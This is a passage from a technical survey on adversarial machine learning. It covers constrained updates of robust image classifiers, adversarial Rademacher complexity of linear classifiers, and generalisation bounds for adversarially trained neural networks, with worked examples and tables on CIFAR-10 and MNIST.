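Angioni and colleagues state both conclusions as limits, but the proof gives only upper bounds. The error on the old model's inputs may stay well below κ, and f̂ may have a lower adversarial risk than g because the relaxed constraint allows models that the original one excludes.

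The theorem also assumes that the old model is independent of the training sample. Otherwise the n₀ examples are not a fair sample of the inputs the old model handles, since it may have memorised some of them. The paper suggests that other techniques could remove this assumption. A simpler remedy is to enforce the constraint on data the old model never saw.

### Does learnability carry over to robust losses?

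Angioni and colleagues assume uniform convergence for a "learnable" class and add that a class learnable in the ordinary sense is also learnable under attack. For a proof, they refer to Rademacher complexity and cite Yin and colleagues, among others. But Yin and colleagues' bound depends on the complexity of the robust losses, which can be large even when the complexity of the ordinary losses is small. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) construct a counterexample, a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense but on which adversarial training can fail at every sample size.

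The theorem still holds if uniform convergence of the robust losses is made an explicit assumption, because the proof uses no other property of the class. It then shows only that adding the update constraint does not worsen the rate in n for a class on which uniform convergence already guarantees that adversarial training works.

### Can a penalty replace the constraint?

The practical method does not solve the constrained problem. It adds a penalty to the training loss, and Angioni and colleagues justify this by stating that the constrained problem is equivalent to

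min over f in F of Rₙ(f, ε) + μR₀,ₙ(f, ε)

for some weight μ ≥ 0. One direction is true for any class. Let h minimise the penalised sum, and set the tolerance to h's own value of R₀,ₙ. A model within this tolerance has a penalty term no larger than that of h. If its Rₙ were also lower, its penalised sum would be lower than the minimum, which is impossible. So h solves the constrained problem for that tolerance.

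An example with three classifiers shows that the converse can fail. Suppose half of the examples are in the group that the old model handled, and the tolerance is 5%.

| Classifier | Error on the old model's examples | Error on the rest | Overall error Rₙ | Penalised sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.38 + 0.04μ |
| C | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.10μ |

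The constrained problem selects B, because C exceeds the tolerance and A has a higher overall error. No weight μ makes the penalty select B, because B beats A only when μ is below 0.5 and beats C only when μ is above 1.33. The penalty selects C when μ is below 1 and A when μ is above 1.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper on constraints in deep learning, give a continuous example with the same outcome. They minimise cos x between 0 and π/2 while requiring sin x to stay below a limit. The solution lies inside the interval, but replacing the constraint with a penalty leads to an endpoint, whatever the penalty's weight. They explain that a fixed penalty can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve. In convex problems, the right weight recovers the constrained solution, provided that suitable Lagrange multipliers exist. Neural networks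 and losses that count errors lack this convexity.

Richer classes reduce the problem. In the example, choosing randomly between A and C for each input would meet the 5% tolerance with an overall error of at most 0.35, which is better than B. *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses* (2021) proves that, under mild conditions, constrained learning over functions has no duality gap even when the loss is not convex, so the best penalised lower bound equals the constrained optimum. The paper separately bounds the errors introduced by restricting the functions to finitely many parameters and by replacing the distribution with a sample. *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning* (2023) also treats the convex case as relatively straightforward and the non-convex case as much more complicated. Even when the optimal values are equal, the penalised minimiser that training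 finds may violate the constraint.

A fixed penalty weight μ still gives a consistency guarantee, but for the combined objective R(f, ε) + μR₀(f, ε). Under uniform convergence, the fitted model comes within 2B(n) + 2μB(n₀) of the lowest possible value of this objective. Its error on the old model's inputs then depends on μ and isn't limited by a stated tolerance.

The training loss of robustness-congruent adversarial training differs further from the theorem's. It combines the usual robust loss with squared distances between the new model's scores and those of two reference models, the old model and a more robust source model. The old model's term applies only where that model is correct, and it penalises any change in the scores, even one that leaves the predicted label correct. The attacker maximises the weighted sum of all three terms, whereas the penalised problem that the authors match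 to this loss has a separate maximum for the old model's term. The maximum of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the maxima, so the two objectives are not identical.

### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Angioni and colleagues tested the method on seven robust image classifiers published between 2019 and 2022. They selected ten updates in which the new classifier had lower clean and adversarial error than the old one but lost robustness on at least 3% of the test images. For each update they fine-tuned the new classifier on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, tuned the penalty weights on another 10,000 and measured errors on 2,000 test images. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

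They compared three kinds of fine-tuning with simply replacing the old classifier. Positive-congruent training keeps the scores close to the old model's on unperturbed images, and its adversarial version does the same on attacked images. The table gives their results as percentages of all test images, averaged over the ten updates. A clean negative flip is an unperturbed image that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong.

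| Update method | Clean error | Adversarial error | Clean negative flips | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement only | 12.1 | 39.2 | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Positive-congruent training | 7.4 | 54.3 | 1.3 | 16.0 |
| Its adversarial version | 9.5 | 43.6 | 1.7 | 7.1 |
| Robustness-congruent adversarial training | 10.4 | 39.5 | 1.9 | 4.7 |

Robustness-congruent adversarial training clearly preserves robustness better than the other two fine-tuning methods. Its advantage over replacement is mostly in clean accuracy. Robustness negative flips fell in seven of the ten updates, but the average reduction of 0.2 percentage points is small compared with the standard deviation of about 0.5 points the authors estimate for a single update.

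They also ran four updates on ImageNet, a larger image collection, where the average rate of these flips fell from 2.4% to 1.9%. That experiment probably comes closer to the theorem's independence assumption because they fine-tuned on ImageNet's validation images, whereas the CIFAR-10 fine-tuning data came from the same 50,000 images that developers normally use to train robust CIFAR-10 classifiers.

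Neither experiment tests the convergence rate, because the number of training images stays fixed within each dataset. The penalty weights were also chosen by validation results, with no set tolerance κ that the updated model had to meet. Testing the 1/√n₀ bound would require solving the constrained problem for a fixed κ at several sample sizes and measuring how far the error on the old model's inputs exceeds κ each time.

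## Adversarial Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers

The 1/√n argument requires a class whose robust losses have a Rademacher complexity of order 1/√n. Linear classifiers with bounded weights are such a class, and an almost exact formula gives the complexity that an attack adds. The added complexity can grow with the input dimension d. How much this matters depends on the size of the inputs relative to the attack.

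The classifiers in this section have no intercept and predict a label of ±1 from the sign of w·x. Their weights satisfy ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, where ‖w‖ₚ is the p-th root of Σⱼ|wⱼ|ᵖ. This norm is the sum of the absolute weights for p = 1, the Euclidean length for p = 2, and the largest absolute weight for p = ∞.

### The worst-case margin

As in the logistic regression example, a maximum-norm attack lowers the margin of a linear classifier by ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case margin is

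min over x′ of y(w·x′) = y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁

If the attacker instead adds a vector δ bounded in another norm, ‖δ‖ᵣ ≤ ε, the margin drops by ε times the dual norm of the weights. The dual norm is the largest value of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ᵣ ≤ 1, and it equals ‖w‖ₛ, where 1/r + 1/s = 1. For example, take w = (3, −4) and ε = 0.1. A maximum-norm attack lowers the margin by 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, and a Euclidean attack lowers it by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If ε limits the sum of the absolute changes, the attacker changes only the coordinate whose weight is larger in absolute value, which lowers the margin by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4.

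An attack lowers all the margins of a given model by the same amount, because the drop depends on the weights but not on x or y.

### From robust losses to margins

Let the loss be φ(y(w·x)), where φ never increases as the margin grows. The input that minimises the margin then also maximises the loss, and the maximum passes inside:

max over x′ of φ(y(w·x′)) = φ(y(w·x) − ε‖w‖₁)

The logistic loss, the hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin) and the error count all have this property. Squared error in regression does not, because a prediction can be too high or too low. Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, split such a loss into separate parts for overprediction and underprediction, which introduces a factor of two in their complexity bound. With more than two classes, they let the attacker choose a separate perturbation for each class score. This gives only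 an upper bound on the robust loss, since one perturbation need not be the worst for every score.

With the hinge loss, adversarial training of a linear classifier minimises the sum of max(0, 1 − y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁) over the examples. This formula gives the inner maximum exactly, and the sum is convex in w, so a standard solver can reach the global minimum. Training can therefore avoid the errors from a weak attack or unfinished training, which add a term to the general guarantee that does not vanish with more data.

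The earlier bound on the complexity of robust losses, L times that of worst-case margins when the slope of φ is at most L in magnitude, comes from the contraction lemma, which Awasthi and colleagues credit to Talagrand. To prove it, hold all the random signs fixed except the first. Let t(f) be the worst-case margin of model f on the first example, and A(f) the signed sum of its losses on the others. Averaged over the two values of the first sign, the largest signed sum is

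½ max over f and g of [A(f) + φ(t(f)) + A(g) − φ(t(g))]

Two models appear because a different model may attain the maximum for each sign. The difference φ(t(f)) − φ(t(g)) is at most L|t(f) − t(g)|. Swapping f and g does not change A(f) + A(g), so the absolute value is unnecessary, and the expression is at most

½ max over f and g of [A(f) + L t(f) + A(g) − L t(g)]

This is the original average with L t in place of φ(t). Repeating the step for each example replaces every loss with L times a margin.

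The lemma gives no bound in the other direction. If φ is constant, all models have the same losses, so the complexity of the losses is zero no matter how large the complexity of the margins is.

### An upper bound

Write u for the average of σᵢyᵢxᵢ over the sample and v for the average of the signs σᵢ. The signed average of the worst-case margins of w is then

w·u − εv‖w‖₁

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so we can bound the two terms separately. The expected maximum of w·u is the clean complexity Rad(F), because the products σᵢyᵢ are independent random signs. For p = 2, it equals W times the expected length of u. The cross terms in ‖u‖² average to zero, so if every input has length at most R, the expectation of ‖u‖² is at most R²/n and the clean complexity is at most WR/√n.

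In the second term, the best choice when v is positive is w = 0. When v is negative, it is the w with the largest ‖w‖₁ in the class. Under the constraint ‖w‖ₚ ≤ W, equal weights of W d^(−1/p) give the largest sum, which is W d^(1−1/p). By symmetry, the expected contribution is εW d^(1−1/p) times half the expected size of v, and that expected size is at most 1/√n. Writing F̃ for the class of worst-case margins,

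Rad(F̃) ≤ Rad(F) + εW d^(1−1/p) / (2√n)

Yin and colleagues prove this bound without the 2 in the denominator. The sharper constant appears in papers by Khim and Loh and by Awasthi and colleagues.

A class containing only the constant functions 0 and 1 also has complexity equal to half the expected size of v, which is about 0.4/√n. The attack therefore adds no more complexity than a single adjustable constant ranging from 0 to εW d^(1−1/p) would. The dimension affects the range of this constant, but not the number of quantities to learn.

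When the dimension d is fixed, both terms shrink like 1/√n, so the attack does not change the exponent of n. But if d grows in proportion to n, the attack term for p = 2 stays constant and the bound no longer tends to zero.

Khim and Loh write the bound for p = 2 differently. They limit the Euclidean norm of the weights by M₂ and the dual norm by a separate constant M, and obtain

M₂R/√n + εM/(2√n)

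The bound can depend on the dimension through M. If M₂ is the only known limit, M can be as large as √d·M₂ for a maximum-norm attack, which gives the earlier bound again. Khim and Loh conclude that perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalisation error, while Yin and colleagues see the dimension factor as evidence that robust generalisation can be hard. The two papers have essentially the same upper bound but treat different quantities as constants.

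Khim and Loh also include an intercept b in their classifiers, but their proof omits it and their bound has no term for it. If b is between −B and B, adding B/√n corrects the bound.

Their risk bound for the hinge loss separates this statistical penalty from the increase in training loss. The robust hinge loss on the sample exceeds the clean hinge loss by at most the product of ε, the dual norm of w, and the share of examples with a worst-case margin below 1. If the attack lowers margins by 0.2 and 30% of the examples are in that group, the training loss rises by at most 0.06. This increase does not go away with more data, but it is zero when every training example keeps a margin of at least 1 under attack.

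### The matching lower bound

Yin and colleagues prove that the upper bound is tight up to a constant factor. There is a universal constant c, between 0 and 1, such that

Rad(F̃) ≥ max { Rad(F), cεW d^(1−1/p) / √n }

Awasthi and colleagues show that c can be 1/(2√2). The proof relies on symmetry. Flipping every random sign does not change the distribution of the signs, and replacing w by −w does not change the class. The complexity is therefore the expected maximum of each of these three expressions:

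w·u − εv‖w‖₁

w·u + εv‖w‖₁

−w·u + εv‖w‖₁

The average of two maxima is at least the maximum of the average. Averaging the first two expressions cancels the attack term and leaves w·u, so the complexity is at least Rad(F). Averaging the last two cancels w·u and leaves εv‖w‖₁, so the complexity is also at least the expected maximum of εv‖w‖₁, which is the attack term in the upper bound before v is replaced by its limit. The complexity is therefore at least the larger of these two quantities and at most their sum, and these bounds differ by at most a factor of two.

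For linear classifiers, an attack therefore cannot reduce the complexity of the margins. It can still reduce the complexity of the losses, as in the earlier example of an attack so strong that nearly all classifiers err on every input.

At p = 1 the factor d^(1−1/p) equals 1. The constraint then directly limits the attack's effect, so the margin drops by at most εW, however many coordinates share the weight. The clean complexity still depends slightly on the dimension. Awasthi and colleagues bound it by W√(2 log(2d)/n) times the largest root-mean-square value of any one coordinate over the sample. Older bounds instead use the largest entry in the data, which can be much bigger. Awasthi and colleagues also improve the clean bounds for other values of p, except p = 2, where their bound matches the known one.

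### Other attack norms

For an attack bounded in the norm ‖·‖ᵣ, the factor is the largest dual norm of any w with ‖w‖ₚ ≤ 1. Awasthi and colleagues show that it equals

max { d^(1 − 1/r − 1/p), 1 }

and that it appears in both the upper and the lower bound.

| Attack limits | Weights bounded in sum (p = 1) | Weights bounded in length (p = 2) | Largest weight bounded (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each coordinate (r = ∞) | 1 | √d | d |
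| Euclidean length (r = 2) | 1 | 1 | √d |
| Sum of absolute changes (r = 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The dimension factor disappears when 1/r + 1/p is at least 1. Awasthi and colleagues therefore recommend regularising the weights with a norm that meets this condition, such as the dual of the attack norm.

This advice has a drawback that the table does not show, because its entries compare classes with the same W. A classifier with k equal non-zero weights has a sum of absolute weights √k times its Euclidean length. If a good classifier needs all d inputs equally, the p = 1 class contains it only when W is √d times larger than for p = 2, which brings back the factor √d. If 100 inputs are enough, W grows by a factor of 10, whatever the dimension. The p = 1 constraint therefore reduces the data needed when a good classifier relies on few inputs. Otherwise, keeping W small replaces estimation error with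 approximation error.

### How large is the cost for images?

CIFAR-10 images have 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so d is 3,072. A common attack radius is ε = 8/255, which makes ε√d about 1.74 and, for p = 2, the attack term about 0.87 W/√n. If pixel values are near 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an image has length about 28. The table compares this case with inputs of length 1 under the same ε. The last two columns give bounds on the excess risk at W = 1, n = 50,000 and 95% confidence, for a loss between 0 and 1 with slope at most 1.

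| Input length | Clean term × √n/W | Attack term × √n/W | Bound without attack | Bound with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 28 | 0.87 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.030 | 0.046 |

The attack increases the complexity bound by 3% for the longer inputs, and about 6% more data offsets this. It increases the bound by 87% for inputs of length 1, and offsetting that takes about 3.5 times as much data.

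The difference depends on how the input length grows with the dimension, not on the dimension alone. If the typical pixel value is a, an image has length a√d, and the ratio of ε√d to that length is ε/a, which does not depend on d. With pixels near 0.5, the ratio is 6% for both a thumbnail and a large photograph. For fixed ε, the ratio grows with d only when the input length grows more slowly than √d, for example when most coordinates are zero.

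Rescaling the data doesn't change the ratio either, provided the attack is rescaled too. Dividing the images by 28 gives them length 1, but it also reduces ε from 8/255 to about 0.001. If ε stays at 8/255, the attack becomes 28 times stronger relative to the image. The typical pixel is then 0.018 and the attacker can change it by 0.031, which is enough to erase an image of uniform brightness.

Excluding some models also limits the attack term when ε√d is larger than the input length R. Take p = 2 and a model with ε‖w‖₁ ≥ WR. Its clean margins are at most WR, so its worst-case margin is zero or negative on every input, and setting all the weights to zero gives a robust loss that is no higher. Neither the fitted model nor the benchmark therefore needs to be one of these models, so the uniform-convergence argument can leave them out. For the remaining models, the attack term is at most WR/(2√n),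 half the clean bound. For inputs of length 1, this reduces the 0.046 in the table to 0.039.

In this setting, the attack therefore raises the complexity part of the bound on excess adversarial risk by at most 50%, whatever the dimension. The lower bound of Yin and colleagues still holds for the full class. When ε√d is much larger than R, that lower bound's growth with √d comes from models that do no better than a model with all weights set to zero.

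### Experiments on handwritten digits

In 2018, Yin and colleagues tested two predictions on MNIST, a collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained linear classifiers for all ten digits on 1,000 images, so that the robust generalisation gap would be easy to see. They could compute the worst perturbations exactly because the models are linear.

In the first experiment, they added λ times the sum of the weights' absolute values to the adversarial training loss. For each pair of ε and λ, they ran ten trials, each with a new random sample of 1,000 images. The gap narrowed as λ increased, in line with the theory for p = 1. A narrower gap does not necessarily mean a lower adversarial risk. With a large enough λ, all the weights are zero and the gap disappears, but the classifier is useless.

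The second experiment set λ to zero and varied the dimension. It used the original images (d = 784), reduced images (d = 196) and enlarged images (d = 3,136). Enlarging an image replaced each pixel of value a with four pixels of value a/2. Reducing it replaced each block of four pixels with one pixel whose value is the square root of the sum of their squares. Both operations preserve the Euclidean length of an image. The gap widened as the dimension increased.

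The result for the enlarged images can equally be explained by attack strength. Four pixels of value a/2 with equal weights contribute as much to the score as the original pixel with twice that weight, but moving all four by ε changes the score as much as moving the original pixel by 2ε. Unequal weights within the block never help against the attack, so finding the best robust linear classifier for the enlarged images at radius ε is the same problem as finding it for the original images at radius 2ε. The experiment supports the prediction that ε√d matters at a fixed input length, but it does not show that higher-resolution images are harder to learn robustly when their pixel values stay the same.

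### Why higher complexity need not mean worse generalisation

An upper bound limits how large the generalisation gap can be, so a higher upper bound under attack is compatible with an unchanged gap. The lower bound does not establish a larger gap either, because it concerns the complexity of margins, not the performance of a trained model. The contraction lemma does not carry a lower bound from margins to losses. Even if the losses have high complexity, this implies only that some models in the class have very different training and true risks, and the fitted model need not be one of them. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their lower bound is for Rademacher complexity and not for generalisation, though they expect complexity to be a tight guide to generalisation in many settings.

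The adversarial Rademacher complexity can be much larger than the generalisation gap. Suppose the first coordinate of x equals the label y and the other d − 1 coordinates are zero. Suppose also that we train with the logistic loss, ε below 1 and weights of Euclidean length at most W. Weight on the zero coordinates adds nothing to the clean margin and reduces the worst-case margin by ε per unit, so adversarial training puts the full weight W on the first coordinate. The worst-case margin is then W(1 − ε) on every training and test example, so the generalisation gap is zero for every n and d. The adversarial complexity of the margins, however, is at least εW√d/(2√(2n)).

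Conclusions can also depend on the complexity measure. Yin and colleagues cite a result by Cullina and colleagues that the VC dimension of linear classifiers, the largest number of points they can label in every possible way, does not increase under attack. For classification error, this gives a uniform-convergence bound of order √(d/n) with or without an attack. Because the bound already depends on the dimension without an attack, it cannot show whether robustness makes that dependence worse for a particular distribution. Proving that robustness requires more data takes a lower bound on the error of the fitted model, or of every possible learner, as in the sample-size comparisons for Gaussian data.

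## Generalisation bounds for adversarially trained neural networks

For a linear classifier, an attack lowers every margin by a known amount, ε times a norm of the weights. Neural networks have no such formula, so a proof has to account for the worst perturbation without an explicit expression for it. Several methods now do this, and for a network of fixed size their bounds still shrink at the rate 1/√n, but the constants in these bounds are far too large to predict the error of a real network.

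A network with J layers computes

f(x) = W_J ρ(W_{J−1} ρ(… ρ(W₁x)))

Each W_j is a matrix of weights, and the activation function ρ acts on each coordinate separately. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, ρ(z) = max(0, z). The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the Frobenius norm of W_j is at most m_j and every input has Euclidean length at most R, and write P for the product m₁m₂⋯m_J.

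### Why the layer-by-layer proof fails

For clean losses, the usual proof removes one layer at a time, a technique known as layer peeling. The last layer can stretch a vector by a factor of at most m_J, and a contraction argument removes the activation function at the cost of a factor of 2. This gives

Rad(J layers) ≤ 2m_J · Rad(J − 1 layers)

If the step is repeated until only a linear function remains, the complexity is at most a multiple of 2^J·PR/√n. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir later reduced the factor 2^J to √J, according to *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026).

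The step works only if both sides of the inequality use the same inputs, and under attack they do not. The left side contains the perturbations that are worst for the whole network, which remain in the expression after the last layer is removed, whereas the adversarial complexity of the smaller class is defined using the perturbations that are worst for the smaller network.

A network with one input and two hidden units shows the difference:

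f(x) = a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x)

For a positive example at x = 0 with ε = 1, the attacker moves the input to −1 when a = 1 and b = −2, which makes f equal to −2. When a = −2 and b = 1, the attacker moves it to 1 instead. Changing only the last layer therefore reverses the direction of the attack.

### A lower bound that grows with the dimension

Yin and colleagues prove that the dimension dependence they found for linear classifiers also occurs in ReLU networks under a maximum-norm attack. They limit the product of the layers' spectral norms to S, where the spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. If R̄ is the root-mean-square length of the inputs, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at least

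cS(R̄ + ε√d) / √n

for a universal constant c.

The dependence on d carries over from linear classifiers, because a network can compute the same function as a linear classifier. Its first layer computes w·x and −w·x, the ReLUs keep the positive parts, the middle layers pass them on unchanged, and the last layer subtracts one from the other. The product of the spectral norms is 2‖w‖₂, so the class contains every linear classifier with weights of length up to S/2. A class is at least as complex as any of its subsets, so the lower bound for these linear classifiers also applies to the networks.

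For clean losses, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky prove an upper bound that depends only logarithmically on the dimension. Their bound also limits the sum of the row lengths of each matrix. The copying network satisfies this restriction up to a constant factor, so the gap between the clean and adversarial bounds does not come from comparing a small class with a large one. The size of the gap in practice again depends on the data. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, ε√d is only 1.74, while the input length is 28.

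### Bounds on a surrogate of the robust loss

The first bounds for networks avoided the inner maximum by replacing the robust loss with a larger loss that is easier to analyse. Khim and Loh's tree transform splits the network into paths from input to output and lets the attacker perturb the input separately on each path. This can greatly exaggerate the attack. The function

f(x) = max(0, 1 + x) + max(0, 1 − x)

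equals 2 everywhere between −1 and 1, so an attack with ε = 1 on the input 0 achieves nothing. If the attacker can use −1 in the first term and 1 in the second, the value falls to 0.

Yin and colleagues use a semidefinite relaxation that Raghunathan and colleagues developed for networks with one hidden layer. Perturbing the input changes the score by at most ε times the largest possible sum of absolute partial derivatives. These derivatives depend on which hidden units are active, and checking every pattern takes too long. The relaxation instead maximises over positive semidefinite matrices, which can be done efficiently. The relaxed maximum is at least as large as the original, so the surrogate loss is at least as large as the robust loss.

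Their theorem bounds the true adversarial error by the surrogate training error at a margin γ, plus terms that shrink as n grows. The attack contributes 2εb₁b₂/(γ√n) to those terms, where b₁ is the sum of the absolute weights in the first layer and b₂ is the sum of the row lengths in the second. The bound does not depend explicitly on the dimension, although b₁ can grow with it when many inputs matter.

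Both surrogates therefore bound the adversarial risk. For the robust generalisation gap, they give only

R(f, ε) − Rₙ(f, ε) ≤ [surrogate training loss − Rₙ(f, ε)] + statistical terms

and the bracket need not shrink with more data. If the robust training error is 5%, the surrogate training error 40% and the statistical terms 3%, the adversarial risk is at most 43%. The gap could be anything up to 38 percentage points, and a larger sample would remove only three of them.

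Gao and Wang use a surrogate that can underestimate the adversarial loss. It is the loss after a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss at the original input. A stronger attack may raise the loss further, so a bound on this surrogate does not bound the adversarial risk. Xiao and colleagues also object to the assumption that the gradient of the loss never falls below a positive constant κ. The bound has κ in a denominator, so it grows without limit as κ approaches zero.

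### One hidden layer

Awasthi and colleagues were able to bound the complexity of the true robust loss for networks with one hidden layer of N units,

f(x) = Σⱼ uⱼρ(wⱼ·x)

Let the absolute values of the output weights uⱼ sum to at most Λ, and let each vector wⱼ have length at most W. For a Euclidean attack and an activation function with ρ(0) = 0 and slope at most 1, the complexity of the worst-case margins is at most

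(WΛ(R + ε)/√n) · (1 + √(d(N + 1) log 36))

The attack only adds ε to the input length. The second factor is much larger, about 1,050 for CIFAR-10 images and 100 hidden units. It remains at ε = 0, where clean bounds need no such factor, so it comes from the proof method, not the attack.

The same paper tries to remove this factor for ReLU networks. It groups the training examples by which hidden units are positive, zero or negative at the worst perturbation. The resulting bound depends on the largest number of groups and on how many different groupings of the sample the weights can produce. Under further assumptions, the number of groups is at most N to a power of order 1/ε². This limit does not depend on d, but it grows without bound as ε shrinks, even though the learning problem then approaches the easier clean one. The generalisation bound also needs a limit on the number of possible groupings.

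### Deep networks: the covering-number argument

Xiao and colleagues bound the complexity of the true robust loss for networks of any depth. They approximate the infinite class of networks by a finite list, and the length of that list, called the covering number, controls the complexity.

1. For each layer, choose finitely many matrices so that every permitted W_j is within δ_j of one of them in Frobenius norm. A layer with p_j weights needs at most (3m_j/δ_j)^(p_j) matrices. Combining them across layers gives the list.

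2. Take any network f and the network g on the list with the nearest weights. Their worst perturbations of an example generally differ. Suppose that f has the higher robust loss, and let x̄ be its worst input. The robust loss of g is at least its loss at x̄, so

 ℓ̃(f; x, y) − ℓ̃(g; x, y) ≤ ℓ(f(x̄), y) − ℓ(g(x̄), y)

If g has the higher robust loss, x̄ is g's worst input instead. Xiao and colleagues call x̄ an intermediate adversarial example. Both networks are then evaluated at the same input, and the argument works without a formula for x̄.

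3. Turn f into g by replacing one matrix at a time while x̄ stays fixed. Under a Euclidean attack, x̄ has length at most R + ε. For ReLU networks, replacing W_j changes the output by at most δ_j(R + ε)P/m_j, since the other layers can stretch a vector by no more than the product of their norms.

4. If the loss has slope at most L, setting δ_j = ζm_j/(JL(R + ε)P) keeps the robust losses of f and g within ζ of each other. With p weights in total, the list contains at most (3JL(R + ε)P/ζ)^p networks.

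5. Dudley's integral, a standard inequality, adds up the contributions of coarse and fine lists and turns these counts into a bound on the complexity.

The result is

Rad(H̃) ≤ 24L(R + ε)P√(p log(3J)) / √n

If no layer has more than h inputs or outputs, p is at most Jh², so the bound scales with the network's size as h√(J log J). For a maximum-norm attack, the same proof works with R + ε√d in place of R + ε. The bound shrinks at the rate 1/√n as long as the network and the limits on its norms stay fixed. If training on more data produces larger weights, the bound for the fitted network shrinks more slowly.

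The theorem assumes that some network has zero robust loss on every example, which rules out the logistic loss. The proof works without this assumption if we subtract the loss of the all-zero network from every function in the class, which leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged.

Xiao and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (R + ε)P/√n for suitable data and a network without nonlinear activation functions. Their upper bound is larger by a factor of h√(J log J). Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir's bound for the setting without an attack does not depend on the width, so it remains open whether width matters under attack or the upper bound is loose.

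They describe their result as strictly tighter than the earlier one for a single hidden layer, because they attribute an extra factor of √log n to the earlier bound. The earlier theorem, by Awasthi and colleagues, contains log 36, although a later passage in that paper has log(9n). With either term, the older bound is numerically smaller for ReLU networks at n = 50,000. Rescaling the hidden units puts the class with product P inside the older class with WΛ = P. The number multiplying √(dN) is then 1.9 with log 36 or 3.6 with log(9n), compared with about 32 in the newer bound.

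| Approach | Hidden layers | Training loss in the bound | Adversarial risk | Robust generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite relaxation | One | Surrogate | Bounded | Extra term that need not shrink |
| Tree transform | Any number | Surrogate | Bounded | Extra term that need not shrink |
| Single-step attack | Any number | Surrogate | Not bounded | Not bounded |
| Awasthi and colleagues | One | True robust loss | Bounded | Bounded |
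| Xiao and colleagues | Any number | True robust loss | Bounded | Bounded |

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds compare a distribution of noisy weights around the trained network with a prior distribution that does not depend on the data. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the first distribution is from the second. If both are normal with standard deviation σ in every coordinate and the prior has mean zero, the divergence is ‖w‖²/(2σ²) for trained weights w. A network that tolerates more random noise in its weights allows a larger σ and therefore has a smaller bound.

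Xiao, Sun and Luo extended this approach to adversarial training in 2023. Jin, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *S2O*, state the result for ReLU networks with h units per layer. In the notation used here, with probability at least 1 − δ, every choice of weights satisfies

adversarial error ≤ R̂_γ + O(√(((R + ε)²J²h log(Jh)Φ + log(Jn/δ)) / (γ²n)))

Φ = (‖W₁‖₂² × … × ‖W_J‖₂²) · Σⱼ ‖W_j‖_F²/‖W_j‖₂²

The margin of an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. R̂_γ is the share of training examples whose margin an attacker can reduce to γ or less. J is again the number of layers, R is the largest Euclidean length of an input, and n is the sample size. ‖W_j‖₂ and ‖W_j‖_F are the spectral and Frobenius norms of W_j. The O notation omits a constant.

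The radius ε enters the bound through the training loss R̂_γ and through the factor R + ε. The factor R + ε comes from the comparison at a common input in the covering argument. Adding noise to the weights changes the worst-case margin by at most the largest change in margin at any single input the attacker can reach, and those inputs have length at most R + ε. An earlier bound by Farnia, Zhang and Tse also had a term proportional to ε/κ, where κ is a lower bound on the size of the loss gradient. Jin and colleagues keep the newer framework but allow the random weights to be correlated, and derive a training penalty that reduces this correlation.

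Suppose that a network has ten layers of 100 units, every matrix has spectral norm 1 and squared Frobenius norm 25, and γ is 1. At n = 50,000 and R = 28, the square root is about 520 without an attack. A maximum-norm attack of 8/255 can change an input by a Euclidean length of at most 1.74, and setting ε to this value raises the square root to about 553. Both values are uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1, and the attack accounts for only 6% of the second.

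### Stability of the training algorithm

All the bounds so far hold for every network in a class, including many that training would never produce. A stability analysis instead studies the training algorithm, measuring how far the fitted parameters can move when one training example changes. If they move by at most λ and the robust loss changes by at most L per unit of movement, the loss on any example changes by at most Lλ. The expected generalisation gap is also at most Lλ, because a training example that is replaced by a fresh one becomes a test example for the refitted network.

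We first consider gradient descent on a clean loss that is convex and smooth (its gradient changes gradually with the parameters), and compare runs on two samples that differ in one example. If the step size η is small enough, the shared examples never increase the distance between the two runs' parameters. Only the differing example can increase it, and that example has weight 1/n in the gradient, so λ is at most 2LηT/n after T steps.

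A robust loss can have kinks even when the clean loss is smooth. For one-input logistic regression with x = 0, the clean loss is log 2 for every weight w. An attack with ε = 0.2 changes the loss to log(1 + exp(0.2|w|)), whose slope jumps from −0.1 to 0.1 at w = 0. If two runs start at w = 0.001 and w = −0.001, one gradient step on this same example with step size η = 0.1 moves them to about −0.009 and 0.009, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.018. In a network, a kink can appear wherever two perturbations give the same maximum loss, because a tiny change in the weights can then switch the attack from one to the other.

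In *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training* (2021), Xing, Song and Cheng apply a bound for non-smooth convex losses to adversarial training. It limits the distance between the runs to the order of

Lη√T + LηT/n

The η√T term does not shrink with n. They also construct a smooth clean loss for which the distance under full gradient descent is actually of order η√T + ηT/n, until it reaches a constant. For stochastic gradient descent, which uses one random example per step, the lower bound is the same when T is at least n. With fewer steps, the first term of the lower bound is multiplied by T/n.

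The number of steps and their size therefore affect the guaranteed rate. The table shows two schedules for n = 50,000.

| Steps T | Step size η | η√T | ηT/n |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 50,000 | 1/√n ≈ 0.0045 | 1 | 0.0045 |
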